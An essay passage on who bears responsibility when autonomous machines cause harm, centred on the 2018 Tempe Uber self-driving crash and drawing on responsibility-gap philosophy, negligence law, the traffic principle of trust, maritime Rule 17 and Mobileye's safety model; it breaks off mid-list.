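# Responsibility for harm caused by autonomous machines: designers, operators, victims and the comparison with road traffic

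## The parties, the kinds of responsibility and the meaning of fault

An autonomous machine selects its own actions without a person directing each one. Self-driving cars are the best-known kind; others include uncrewed ships and robots that lift patients in care homes. When such a machine injures somebody, the people who built it, the people who operate it and the injured person may each have done something wrong. Philosophers and lawyers disagree about how to divide responsibility among them, and many of their proposals come from the rules for road accidents and defective products. They also disagree about whether a victim's carelessness makes the builders and operators less blameworthy or only reduces the compensation they owe.

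A crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018, raises nearly all of these issues. A test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she was pushing a bicycle across a wide road. The car was driving itself, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. Her death was the first involving an autonomous test vehicle.

### The Tempe crash

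The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's own data to describe the last seconds before impact in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. The software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next four seconds or so, the label switched between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and at each switch the software discarded its record of where she had been. A person walking steadily across the road therefore registered as standing still or travelling along the next lane. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design prevented it from assigning the goal of crossing the road to anyone away from a crosswalk.

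The software did not place Herzberg fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her required harder braking than the limit Uber had set for the system, 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g). In that situation, the system was designed to withhold all emergency braking for one second, to guard against false alarms and let the human take over, but it did not signal to the human that the second had begun. When the second ended, an alarm sounded and the system planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

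Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which built the system, had made several choices that mattered that night. The Volvo had factory-fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with the factory system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but a closed-course test by Thatcham Research in Britain supported its finding. About five months before the crash, Uber had also begun to cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It filmed its drivers but rarely reviewed the footage, and it had no safety division or formal safety plan. Its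 drivers routinely encountered jaywalkers and trained with motorised dummy pedestrians, but the software made no provision for jaywalking.

The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was there to watch the road. Video from inside the car shows her looking down towards the centre console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, and streaming records show a television programme playing on her account for the whole trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up again with one second left. NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting in time to prevent the crash. But Vasquez's lawyers said the programme was playing on a personal phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking at an Uber messaging program on her work phone (Newsday, 2023). NTSB regarded her inattention as a typical effect of "automation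 complacency", in which people who supervise a machine that seldom fails become less attentive, and concluded that Uber had not done enough to counter it.

Herzberg crossed at night in dark clothes, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk and near signs directing pedestrians to use it. Arizona law required her to yield to the car. Her blood contained methamphetamine at a level that strongly indicates impairment, and she could have seen the car's headlights from 350 feet away. But Arizona law also required drivers to "exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway", and the median beside the crash site had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath and that the city later removed.

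The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against their complacency, as well as Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The agency does not assign fault or blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil suits for damages.

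The courts decided much less. The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the charging decision to Sheila Polk, the attorney for another Arizona county. Polk (2019) replied in a short letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on the company's part, but gave no reasons. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment instead, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled with Herzberg's family on undisclosed terms eleven days after her death. In *Uber Settles With Family of Victim Killed in Self-Driving Car Accident*, Vanian (2018) pointed out that the settlement let the company avoid a possible precedent on who must pay when a self-driving car kills someone.

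### Designer, operator and victim

The designer is the person or firm that builds the machine and decides how it behaves and what safeguards it has. The operator is the person or firm that puts the machine to use or supervises it. In Tempe, Uber was both, because it wrote the driving software and ran the test. Vasquez was an operator in the narrower sense that she supervised the car, and the NTSB uses the word only for her. In other cases the designer and operator are different parties, as when a hospital buys a machine that another company made. Where the distinction doesn't matter, "originator" means whoever created the danger by making or using the machine. The victim is the person who suffers the harm, whether or not they were careless.

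An operator can do only what the designer has left to her. In the Tempe case, Vasquez got an alarm a fifth of a second before impact. Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) map the responsibilities in that case in *What's my role?* and argue that Uber's shortfalls increased the burden on her. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, use the term "liability sink" for the human nearest the machine who absorbs the legal consequences of other people's decisions, and give Vasquez as a real example. In their view she was certainly negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability for a crash with well-documented engineering failures behind it.

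### Four meanings of "responsible"

Much confusion in these cases comes from the word "responsible", which can mean that someone caused a harm, that someone deserves blame, that a result is someone's doing, or that someone must pay. Porter and colleagues take similar distinctions from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

Causing a harm is the least demanding of these, because a person need only be one of its causes. The test that Porter and colleagues recommend counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the result. In Tempe, one such set consists of a car heading for Herzberg at speed, a driver looking down, disabled emergency brakes and Herzberg's presence in the lane. If any one of these had been missing, the rest would probably not have been enough to kill her. Uber, Vasquez, Herzberg and the software therefore all helped to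 cause the death, although nobody proposes to punish the software.

Culpability is how much blame a person deserves for acting as he or she did. It depends on the conduct and on what the person knew and could have done, and it can exist without harm. In the Tempe case, Vasquez looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the first loop of the route, about 23 minutes before the crash and on the same section of road, but the car hit nobody. That conduct was at least as bad as the five-second lapse that preceded Herzberg's death, even though the road was clear.

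Outcome responsibility is the degree to which a result can be attributed to a person's free and informed action. Someone who smashes a car window to free a child from the heat is fully responsible for the broken glass but deserves no blame for it. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, relies on the same distinction, taken from the philosopher T.M. Scanlon, between whether a harm is attributable to someone and whether that person is blameworthy for it. Attribution normally requires that the person could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen the result. Both conditions come in degrees. Ryan and colleagues, for example, treat Uber's poor safety culture as a voluntary failing but hesitate over whether its poor risk analysis was voluntary, because staff feared for the organisation's survival and felt discouraged from raising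 safety concerns. Such pressure may well excuse an engineer, but it is harder to see how it excuses the company, since much of it came from within the company.

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Criminal punishment is separate and has its own conditions, usually including a guilty state of mind. Liability can fall on someone who did nothing blameworthy, most plainly when an employer has to pay for an employee's wrong, which lawyers call vicarious liability. Fortune's *Arbitrator says Uber was 'vicariously liable' for a driver’s negligence* (2026) describes the case of a 23-year-old woman who died after her Uber driver pulled over along a highway in southern California and a vehicle struck her. The arbitrator rejected Uber's argument that it was merely a technology platform, held it vicariously liable for the driver's negligence, and awarded her parents $40 million.

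Ryan and colleagues list the parties to the Tempe crash with causal contribution in one column and liability in another, and the two columns hardly match. They mark Vasquez, Uber, Herzberg and the regulators all as causal contributors. Under liability, they list Vasquez's guilty plea, "none" for Herzberg and the regulators, and "not tested" for Uber. They regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to find out how a court would have ruled on Uber's liability.

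### Negligence, strict liability and contributory fault

Negligence is the failure to take the care that a reasonable person would have taken. A driver who reads a text message and runs into a car waiting at a red light is negligent. To win compensation for negligence in a common-law country such as the United States or England, the injured person must show that the other party owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the duty covered. Negligence is evidence of culpability but not an exact measure of it, because the standard is a reasonable person, not the particular defendant. A nervous beginner who is trying hard can be negligent while deserving little blame.

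Strict liability does not depend on proof of negligence. If a hidden flaw makes the handle of a new kettle snap and the owner is scalded, the manufacturer may have to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. The owner has to prove the defect and the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Contributory fault is carelessness by the victim that helped to cause the harm or made it worse. A cyclist who rides at night without lights and collides with a speeding car has helped to cause the collision. A passenger who leaves a seat belt unfastened has not helped to cause a crash but may suffer worse injuries in it. Many courts now reduce such a victim's compensation in proportion to the victim's share of the fault, a rule known as comparative fault. If the claim by Herzberg's family had gone to trial, the way she crossed the road would have been an obvious reason to consider such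 a reduction. A lower award would not by itself have shown that Uber or Vasquez had behaved any better.

### What "autonomous" means, and why the machine is not to blame

Philosophers call a being autonomous if it governs itself, and the word often suggests moral standing, but engineers use it in a more modest sense. Porter's thesis divides machine autonomy into independence from direct human intervention, continuous human oversight and explicit human instruction, and a machine can have more of one than of another. The Tempe car steered and braked without human help, and its software had learned to classify objects from data instead of following a complete set of written rules. Vasquez was supposed to oversee the car continuously, but it went unsupervised for long stretches.

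Porter and colleagues state that AI systems are not legal persons in any legal system, so they cannot owe legal duties or be liable. A company is a legal person, which is why Herzberg's family could make a claim against Uber but not against its software. Most philosophers also deny that current machines are moral agents, for various reasons, including that machines lack consciousness or understanding. Porter and colleagues deny it because a machine cannot choose not to act as it does. Porter's earlier thesis, however, allows that an adaptive machine that had learned genuine regard for others might one day carry a small share of responsibility. For now, blame falls on people and firms, unless, as some philosophers argue, a machine's independence can leave a "responsibility gap", a harm for which no human can fairly be blamed.

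These definitions leave open how designer, operator and victim share responsibility for what an autonomous machine does. They also leave open whether the victim's care or carelessness changes the originator's culpability, a question that has had less attention. Ryan and colleagues left Herzberg out of their diagrams because she had no assigned task, though they grant that road users arguably bear some responsibility for following the rules.

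If the same failings had killed Herzberg while she was sober and using the crosswalk 380 feet to the north, Vasquez would still have been looking down and Uber would still have disabled the car's factory emergency braking. On one view, both would be just as culpable as they actually were, and only the compensation owed to her family could differ. On the rival view, people who create a danger may count on others to take some care, so their conduct is worse when it endangers people who have taken it. Even on that view, Uber would struggle to claim that it did not expect Herzberg to cross where she did, since it trained its drivers to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks.

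## Whether a machine's autonomy frees its designer and operator from blame

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that responsibility depends on control, so some harms done by learning machines are nobody's fault, because nobody could have controlled or predicted what the machine did. With an ordinary machine, the operating instructions usually settle who is responsible for an accident. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows how candles behave. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because the user had no reason to expect an explosion and no way to prevent it.

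The argument runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if he or she had enough control over what caused it and could foresee it.
2. Nobody has that control or foresight over some of the things a learning machine does.
3. Therefore nobody deserves blame for the harm that those actions cause.

Matthias describes a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had changed its own settings since delivery. In another of his examples, a robot dog discovers that galloping saves its battery, and then runs into a small child. Such machines have to make errors to learn, so the designer cannot remove all the errors beforehand. Human supervision does not solve the problem when the machine has more information than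 its supervisor or works too fast to follow. Matthias thinks that society will not give up such machines and so faces a growing class of harms for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias treats moral and legal responsibility together for most of the paper, which makes the conclusion look broader than it is. Even if nobody deserves blame for the child's injury, a court could make the manufacturer pay under strict liability. Matthias also notes that societies already spread the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. The argument therefore mainly challenges the idea that someone is to blame. It is strongest for machines that keep learning in use, because if the software stops changing before release, its designer can at least test the version that people will encounter.

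### Foreseeing a kind of harm

A person can be negligent without foreseeing the exact event. A driver who speeds past a school is negligent even though he doesn't know whether a child will step into the road. Gless, Silverman and Weigend (2016), in *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?*, compare the people behind a self-teaching robot to a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. The manager could not escape blame by pleading that tigers are unpredictable, since that is the reason for caging them. They argue that a robot's unpredictability likewise creates a duty of care. They also mention a South Korean woman whose robot vacuum cleaner sucked up her hair while she was napping on the floor. The designer did not have to foresee her nap, only that the machine would sometimes come across something on a floor that it should leave alone.

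Matthias anticipates part of this reply. A manufacturer may know that 97 percent of its lifts run within 1 percent of their best performance, but Matthias argues that this doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't help to decide who is responsible. Blame doesn't depend on a guarantee, however. A manufacturer that knows how often its machines fail knows roughly how much danger it is imposing on other people, and a careful manufacturer would consider that danger before selling the machines. Porter therefore counts harms within a machine's known error rate as foreseen.

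Still, blame requires some failing in how a person dealt with a foreseeable danger, not just knowledge that something might go wrong. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, give the example of someone who plans a holiday with due care, knowing that the plane could crash, and who is not responsible for his own death if it does. The comparison is imperfect, because the traveller risks his own life and the user of a machine risks other people's. But a careful motorist also knows that she may hit somebody one day, and few people would blame her for a collision she could not have avoided.

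Whether an injury was foreseeable also depends on how broadly the danger is described. "It may hurt somebody" covers every injury that a moving machine could cause, so on that description every injury is foreseeable. Gless and colleagues recognise that this would bring the people behind the machine close to strict liability in criminal law. At the other extreme, they describe a person who touches a wire with no reason to suspect that it will set off a bomb, and who is not negligent. A sensible middle course is to ask whether the description is specific enough to suggest a precaution. An engineer who knows that the sensors may miss a child in broken sunlight can test for that. Knowing only that the car may do something strange is much less useful, though it may be a reason to test for longer or to limit where the car can go.

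### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

Matthias's point about control concerns the moment when the machine acts. Many philosophers reply by tracing blame to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it hits a child, but that is no excuse, because the driver chose to drink and then to drive. Likewise, people choose how independent to make a machine, how thoroughly to test it, whether to release it and where to use it. In a footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers, but calls this "a different point". The concession still means that a person can deserve blame in connection with the harm without controlling the lift when it goes wrong.

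Porter examines the claim about control using an account by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that account, a person guides an action if it comes from her own decision-making and responds to her reasons. She has a further kind of control if she could have done otherwise, which for a machine means she could have stopped it. Porter finds that a machine's behaviour always comes from human decisions in one respect, because designers decide how it works and users decide to switch it on. But it doesn't always respond to their reasons, since a learning machine may react to features of its surroundings that no human would think relevant. The power to stop the machine may also be useless if there are only seconds to use it. Porter therefore accepts that people sometimes lack control at the critical moment, but denies that this leaves nobody responsible.

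Porter argues that someone who delegates a task must answer for the results as if she had acted personally, because she started the task, put a substitute in her place and authorised it to act for her. With a self-driving car, the people who delegate are the user, the engineers who set the car's limits and the regulators who approve it.

People who delegate a task to a machine are answerable for the harm it causes (outcome responsibility), but whether they deserve blame (culpability) depends on how good the decision to delegate was. Blame can be traced back to the drunk driver's earlier choice because that choice was plainly wrong. The engineers who released a well-tested machine may have chosen well, in which case their decision gives no grounds for blame. Porter asks whether the decision to delegate was negligent, whether it took account of factors such as who would bear the risk and who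 would benefit, and whether its purpose justified the risk.

Porter imagines a woman named Jacinta, whose self-driving car injures a child on the way to the supermarket. In Porter's view, if the journey was only a vanity trip in a new car, Jacinta is partly to blame, even if nobody was negligent. Yet people drive ordinary cars to the supermarket for convenience every day, and nobody thinks that this alone makes them culpable for an unavoidable accident. Porter argues that delegating to a machine imposes a special kind of risk, which the user has little control over and which may cause accidents that a human driver would not have caused. But if the car drives more safely than Jacinta does, her decision to use it reduced the danger to the child, and it is hard to see why she should deserve more blame than if she had been driving.

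### The cases that remain

Porter sets negligence aside and asks how a machine could still cause harm that nobody foresaw. Designers can make an honest mistake, as when a homework robot gives a 17-year-old graphic accounts of Nazi medical experiments because nobody realised how distressing that level of detail would be. Conscientious engineers can also miss a software bug. Porter thinks that some human control remains in both cases, because the machine's behaviour reflects human reasoning, even though that reasoning was faulty.

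Two other kinds of case are harder. In a genuine accident, the machine behaves as expected but an unknown fact about its surroundings leads to harm. In Porter's example, a missile destroys a terrorist munitions factory as intended, but the debris contaminates a village's only source of clean water, which nobody knew was at risk. The other kind is emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions nobody designed, either between the parts of a complex machine or between the machine and its surroundings. Porter's example is a lifting robot in a care home that wrenches a resident's shoulders and wrists because he expressed his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower was running outside.

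Matthias's second premise holds for emergent behaviour and for some genuine accidents. If the designer and operator also took proper care beforehand and had a good reason for using the machine, there is no earlier fault to blame them for. Porter calls this a gap in blame, not in responsibility, because the harm is still attributable to the people who delegated to the machine. Matthias might fairly reply that a gap in blame is itself troubling.

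The gap is much smaller than the original argument suggests, however. Porter's examples are imaginary, and Porter deliberately assumes that the designers and operators were not negligent. Someone investigating a real injury of this kind would ask why nobody had tested the lifting robot with background noise. The Tempe crash does not fall in this gap, because Uber had chosen to switch off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking while its own system was driving, and its software made no provision for jaywalkers.

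### The human nearest the machine

Many people who work on self-driving cars reject Matthias's conclusion. Milford, Elger and Shaw (2025), in *'That's just weird'*, interviewed 46 experts involved in developing, deploying and regulating the vehicles, and found a shared feeling that humans will ultimately be responsible for how the vehicles behave in collisions. These opinions do not refute either premise, and they leave open which humans should be held responsible. De Jong (2020), in *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies*, contrasts two companies' responses to crashes in 2016. Google accepted partial responsibility when its car hit a bus, whereas Tesla, after a fatal crash, emphasised that its customers had to assume "control and responsibility".

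One way to make users responsible is to require them to watch the road and take over when necessary. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, think such a duty is legitimate as long as it reduces accidents and applies only where the user could reasonably have seen the danger and reacted in time. They doubt it will work once cars drive better than people. German cars had about one injury accident per 1.46 million kilometres between 2005 and 2009. The user of a safer car would have to stay alert for a danger that arose perhaps once in two million kilometres, and might also cause accidents by taking over when nothing was wrong. The duty would also prevent disabled and elderly people, who stand to gain a great deal from self-driving cars, from using them alone.

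Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's main objection is moral. When a state declares that someone's inattention killed another person, it makes a factual claim that should be true. If people typically cannot stay attentive enough or react fast enough to prevent such accidents, the declaration is a form of defamation. This is a good reason to reject a duty that people typically cannot fulfil, but it does not excuse a user who had plenty of warning and ignored it.

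Elish (2019) describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* how blame can fall on the nearest human even without such a rule. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", a human who had limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

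Elish's examples include Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalling. One of the pilots then raised the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At one point the nose was so high that the computer rejected the readings and stopped the stall warning, which came back each time a pilot lowered the nose. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them. Elish finds a similar pattern after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Newspapers reported "human error" by operators who had turned off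 vital pumps, but the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and the plant's managers had neglected a recurring fault in the filters.

Operators are not always blamed. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer rather than the technicians operating it. Elish suggests that this was partly because investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became public, and partly because the technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned.

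A handful of famous accidents cannot show how often operators take the blame for others, and Elish does not claim that the operators in them were faultless. The Air France pilots, for instance, should have had enough time and knowledge to recover from the stall. Elish's concept is most useful when combined with Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's condition that the person must have had a real chance to prevent the accident. Vasquez is a mixed case by that standard. Soon after the crash, the Tempe police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver could face charges, which fits Elish's account, but an attentive driver would have had time to brake.

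### Making the users answer

If users have no real chance to intervene, they might still have to answer for choosing to use the machine. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggest that all users of self-driving cars share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance, which might depend on the distance they drive. Each user takes much the same risk with other people's safety, and chance largely determines whose car hits someone. The scheme would cover only well-maintained cars that nobody had tampered with. Users would pay because they take part in a dangerous practice, and paying would not imply that they had done anything wrong.

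This proposal leaves the gap in blame and covers only the cost of the harm. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke discuss a different scheme, in which a senior official agrees in advance to take responsibility for whatever a machine does. They report the objection that compensation does not satisfy the desire to hold a wrongdoer to account. The same objection applies to a shared fund. It has force if someone acted wrongly and the fund lets that person escape notice. If nobody did, nobody deserves punishment, and leaving the desire to punish unsatisfied wrongs no one. A more practical worry is that a fund that also paid for avoidable defects would give manufacturers less reason to prevent them. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin acknowledge that complete protection from liability would have this effect.

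Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke want to hold users responsible in a stronger sense. They begin with the theory that people who violate the rights of others forfeit some of their own, which is why the state may punish them. On this view, everyone's right to act without interference comes with a duty to respect the same right in others. A machine cannot have this duty, so it does not have the right either. Users lend the machine their own right and so become responsible for what it does, even before it acts. The same reasoning applies to cars and weapons, whether the user is a person, a company or a state.

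Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke admit that this is a restricted kind of responsibility. They compare the user to someone who helps an old man load a sofa into his car and later learns that the man was stealing it. The helper contributed to the theft and has to answer for it, but not as a thief would. The comparison seems to weaken their case, because they set out to establish the kind of responsibility that makes someone deserve blame or punishment. Most people would not think the helper deserved either, though they would expect him to explain what happened and perhaps to help recover the sofa. The theory of forfeiture has a similar problem, because people forfeit rights by doing wrong, and whether a careful user has done wrong is the point in dispute.

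Another objection is that manufacturers will become careless if users take the blame. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reply that a manufacturer remains responsible for its own negligence, and that the user is responsible only when the manufacturer has done its part and given the user enough information to make a proper choice. They add that cautious customers would favour safer machines, though this assumes that customers can tell which machines are safer. If a government required everyone to use self-driving cars, it would also be odd to blame people for a choice the state had made for them.

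### Limits on criminal negligence

Criminal law needs a firmer basis for blame than a compensation scheme does, because a conviction brings punishment and public condemnation. Gless and colleagues explain that under German law people are criminally negligent if they cause a harm they could have foreseen and fail to take the care needed to avert it, while American law requires a gross deviation from reasonable care. They apply these rules to producers, programmers and owners, all of whom they call "operators". In Germany, a producer who sold a robot lawfully can still commit a crime later by ignoring accident reports or failing to recall the product.

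Gless and colleagues also consider whether a robot's own behaviour might break the link between its designer or operator and the injury. If a careless driver puts someone in hospital and an arsonist then burns the hospital down, the law may not attribute the victim's death to the driver. Gless and colleagues do not think a robot's behaviour should generally have the same effect. A swerve that looks spontaneous may result from careless programming, and since nobody can punish the robot, the victim would have no one to hold criminally responsible. The point about programming is sound, but the lack of anyone else to punish does not make a producer guilty.

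Gless and colleagues nevertheless want to limit criminal liability. They argue that if companies could be convicted however careful they were, robots would disappear from the market, along with their benefits. Those benefits might include fewer road deaths. Germany had 3,377 in 2014, most of them due to human error. Gless and colleagues propose requiring producers to use the best available knowledge and technology in building, testing and monitoring their robots, and to withdraw a car if they cannot explain or fix its malfunctions. A producer who did all this would commit no crime if the car still learned to do something harmful. The person it hurt would be the victim of a risk that society had accepted. The standard would be stricter for robots of less social value, such as toys.

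Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object to a similar proposal, which treats harm from sufficiently safe machines as accidental. They point out that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than her colleagues is still responsible when she does something wrong. But the employee did something wrong, whereas the proposal concerns cases in which the producer has taken every reasonable precaution and the machine is incapable of wrongdoing.

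A more troubling problem is that the victim may never have agreed to the risk. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin partly answer this when they discuss whether self-driving cars sacrifice some people to save others. A modern windscreen occasionally delays a rescue and causes a death, but fitting one is still in every passenger's interest because it makes each of them safer overall. They argue that the same is true of self-driving cars unless some identifiable group faces a greater risk than before. Porter imagines a car whose sensors are slower to detect a child with dark skin against the shadows of trees. If a producer knew of this flaw and sold the car anyway, it could not excuse itself by saying that society had accepted the risk, because the flaw would put some children in more danger than others.

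## How traffic rules settle fault before a collision

Under the proposal to excuse producers who take every reasonable precaution, people would have to argue after each accident about what was reasonable. Road traffic depends less on such arguments. The law requires a driver to stop at a red light, so she doesn't have to work out how much care she owes to the people crossing. If she drives on and hits somebody, a court can find her at fault without knowing what she was thinking.

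### What the rules do

Some traffic rules merely coordinate drivers. It matters little whether a country drives on the left or the right, as long as everybody there does the same. Other rules, such as the rule to give way at a stop sign, assign priority where two paths cross. Both kinds let road users know what to expect of each other, so strangers can pass a metre or two apart at high speed without signalling. After a collision, a court can also use these rules to judge fault from observable facts, such as the colour of a light or the speed of a car.

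This standard suits machines, which have no state of mind for a court to examine. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) translated the UK Highway Code's rules on junctions into structured English that a computer can run as a program. In their simulation of three roads and two junctions, vehicles check the rules before they move. Monitoring programs record possible violations, and other programs decide whether each one deserves a penalty or falls under an exception. Sartor and colleagues want a single code for human and automated drivers, so that people can question an automated car's driving on the same grounds as a person's.

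Much of the Highway Code is hard to treat this way. Rules with the word "must" restate legislation, and a driver who breaks one commits an offence. Most of the others describe what a good driver "should" do, in phrases such as "take extra care". Under Rule 171, a driver must stop behind the line at a stop sign and then wait for a safe gap in the traffic. A camera can show whether the car stopped, but whether the gap was safe depends on speeds, brakes and reaction times, and the rule sets no minimum gap.

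Sometimes the rules don't determine who goes first. If four cars reach an unmarked crossroads at the same time in a country where drivers give way to the right, each has to wait for the car on its right. Strelau and Deml, in *Understanding and resolving deadlock situations*, study similar cases at T-junctions and note that accidents at junctions often happen because drivers misapply the priority rules. Human drivers usually resolve a deadlock by waving or edging forward, but a designer has to decide in advance what an autonomous vehicle will do.

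Breaking a rule is good evidence of negligence, but it isn't quite the same thing. Yokota (横田), writing about Japanese law, describes a driver who keeps pace with the surrounding cars at 50 km/h where the limit is 40, and so breaks the law without disturbing the order of the traffic. A driver who travels at the limit in thick fog may break no specific rule and still be negligent.

### The principle of trust

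Traffic would barely move if every driver had to prepare for every mistake others might make. Many legal systems therefore accept a principle of trust, under which a road user may expect others to obey the rules until there is a sign that they will not. Kirschbaum (1980), in *Der Vertrauensschutz im deutschen Straßenverkehrsrecht*, traces the German version to the early 1930s, when it began to replace what he calls an "axiom of distrust".

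Austria's road traffic code, the StVO, requires constant caution and mutual consideration but lets each road user trust others to follow the rules (JUSLINE, *§ 3 StVO 1960*). In OGH (1970), the Austrian Supreme Court held that a driver who has kept all the rules need not allow for someone else's violation unless there is a special reason to. The court explained in OGH (1994) that this principle of trust limits the duty of care itself, as a form of "permitted risk".

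In a German case reported by the trade publication trans.info, a driver pulled out into the road while a large vehicle blocked the view, and collided with a car in the moving traffic. The court held that the blocked view called for more care from the driver pulling out, who should have used a guide if necessary. The other driver had priority, did not have to expect a vehicle to emerge suddenly, and was not negligent at all.

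The principle therefore affects culpability as well as compensation. Suppose that a motorist passes a pedestrian who is waiting at a red light, and the pedestrian steps out too late for her to brake. If she was driving properly, she has done nothing wrong, because she could reasonably expect the pedestrian to wait. The pedestrian's mistake does not in itself excuse her. If she had been looking at her phone, she would have been careless even if the pedestrian had waited. Austrian law similarly allows people to rely on the principle only if they have themselves taken the care that road safety requires (OGH, 1962).

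Yokota reports that Japanese lawyers dispute whether the principle applies to civil claims at all. Courts there sometimes treat a driver's slight misjudgment as negligence and then cut the compensation heavily because the victim broke the rules. A victim's violation can therefore mean that the driver was not at fault, or it can leave the driver at fault but reduce the compensation.

### When trust runs out

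A driver who can see that someone is breaking the rules may no longer trust that person to start obeying them. The Austrian court established this in OGH (1962) and refined it in later decisions. The same applies to a driver who would have noticed the violation by paying proper attention. If some pedestrians in a group set off across the road and the rest stay in the middle, a driver may not assume that the whole group will wait. If the situation is unclear, drivers must assume the more dangerous interpretation. But the duty to react has limits, and the court did not blame a driver who failed to brake as hard as possible after seeing an oncoming vehicle 200 metres away on the wrong side of the road.

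The Austrian code does not let drivers trust certain people to follow the rules: children, people with a white stick or a visible impairment, and anyone whose behaviour shows that they cannot cope with traffic. Drivers must slow down near them and be ready to brake to avoid harming them. According to the notes to OGH (1974), the exception for children normally applies only if the driver can see them or if something, such as a nearby school, suggests that they are about. The court added in 2021 that drivers must always expect pre-school children on the road to break the rules.

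German courts went further and did not protect drivers who trusted others not to commit "typical" violations, the kind that experience teaches drivers to expect. Kirschbaum, who reviewed decisions published between 1954 and 1978, asks what a principle with so many exceptions is worth. One of those decisions concerned a slow lorry joining a motorway after a bend. The lorry driver could not count on motorway drivers to go slowly enough to stop within the distance they could see, so he had to wait at the end of the slip lane for a large enough gap.

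The exception for typical violations makes it harder to settle fault in advance. If many drivers break a rule, careful people must allow for it and can no longer rely on the rule to know what to expect. Yet without the exception, a driver could ignore a danger she knew about simply because the other person would be to blame for it.

### Rule 17 at sea

The international collision regulations for ships, agreed in 1972, deal with the same problem in stages. If two power-driven vessels are crossing and might collide, the one that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way. Under Rule 17, the crew of the other ship, the "stand-on" vessel, must keep its course and speed. Holding course and speed is a duty as well as a right, because the crew giving way can plan a safe turn only if they know where the other ship will be.

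The stand-on crew may take avoiding action once it becomes apparent that the other crew is not doing what the regulations require. Once the ships are so close that the other crew cannot prevent a collision alone, the stand-on crew must do whatever will best help to avoid one.

Rule 17 allows a period in which the stand-on crew may act but doesn't have to, because if both crews turn at once, they may turn into each other. For the same reason, a stand-on crew that acts early in a crossing should avoid, if possible, turning to port for a ship on its port side. The rule also states that the give-way vessel must still keep out of the way. If the give-way crew does nothing and the stand-on crew reacts too late, both are at fault.

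An experienced officer can judge when another crew's failure has become "apparent" and when two ships are "so close" that both must act. The designer of an uncrewed ship has to turn these phrases into distances and times. The designer of a self-driving car must do the same for the "safe gap" at a stop sign.

### A formula for safe distance

The best-known attempt to do this for cars is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model from Mobileye, a company that makes driving systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They argue that test driving alone cannot prove a car safe enough. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. To show that a car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and start again whenever it changed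 the planning software.

They also accept that no car can guarantee to avoid every collision. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway has no escape if the vehicles around it close in. RSS therefore has a more modest aim, which is that the car should never cause an accident and should make up for reasonable mistakes by others. It interprets the legal duty of care through five rules:

1. Don't run into the car in front.
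2. Don't cut in recklessly.
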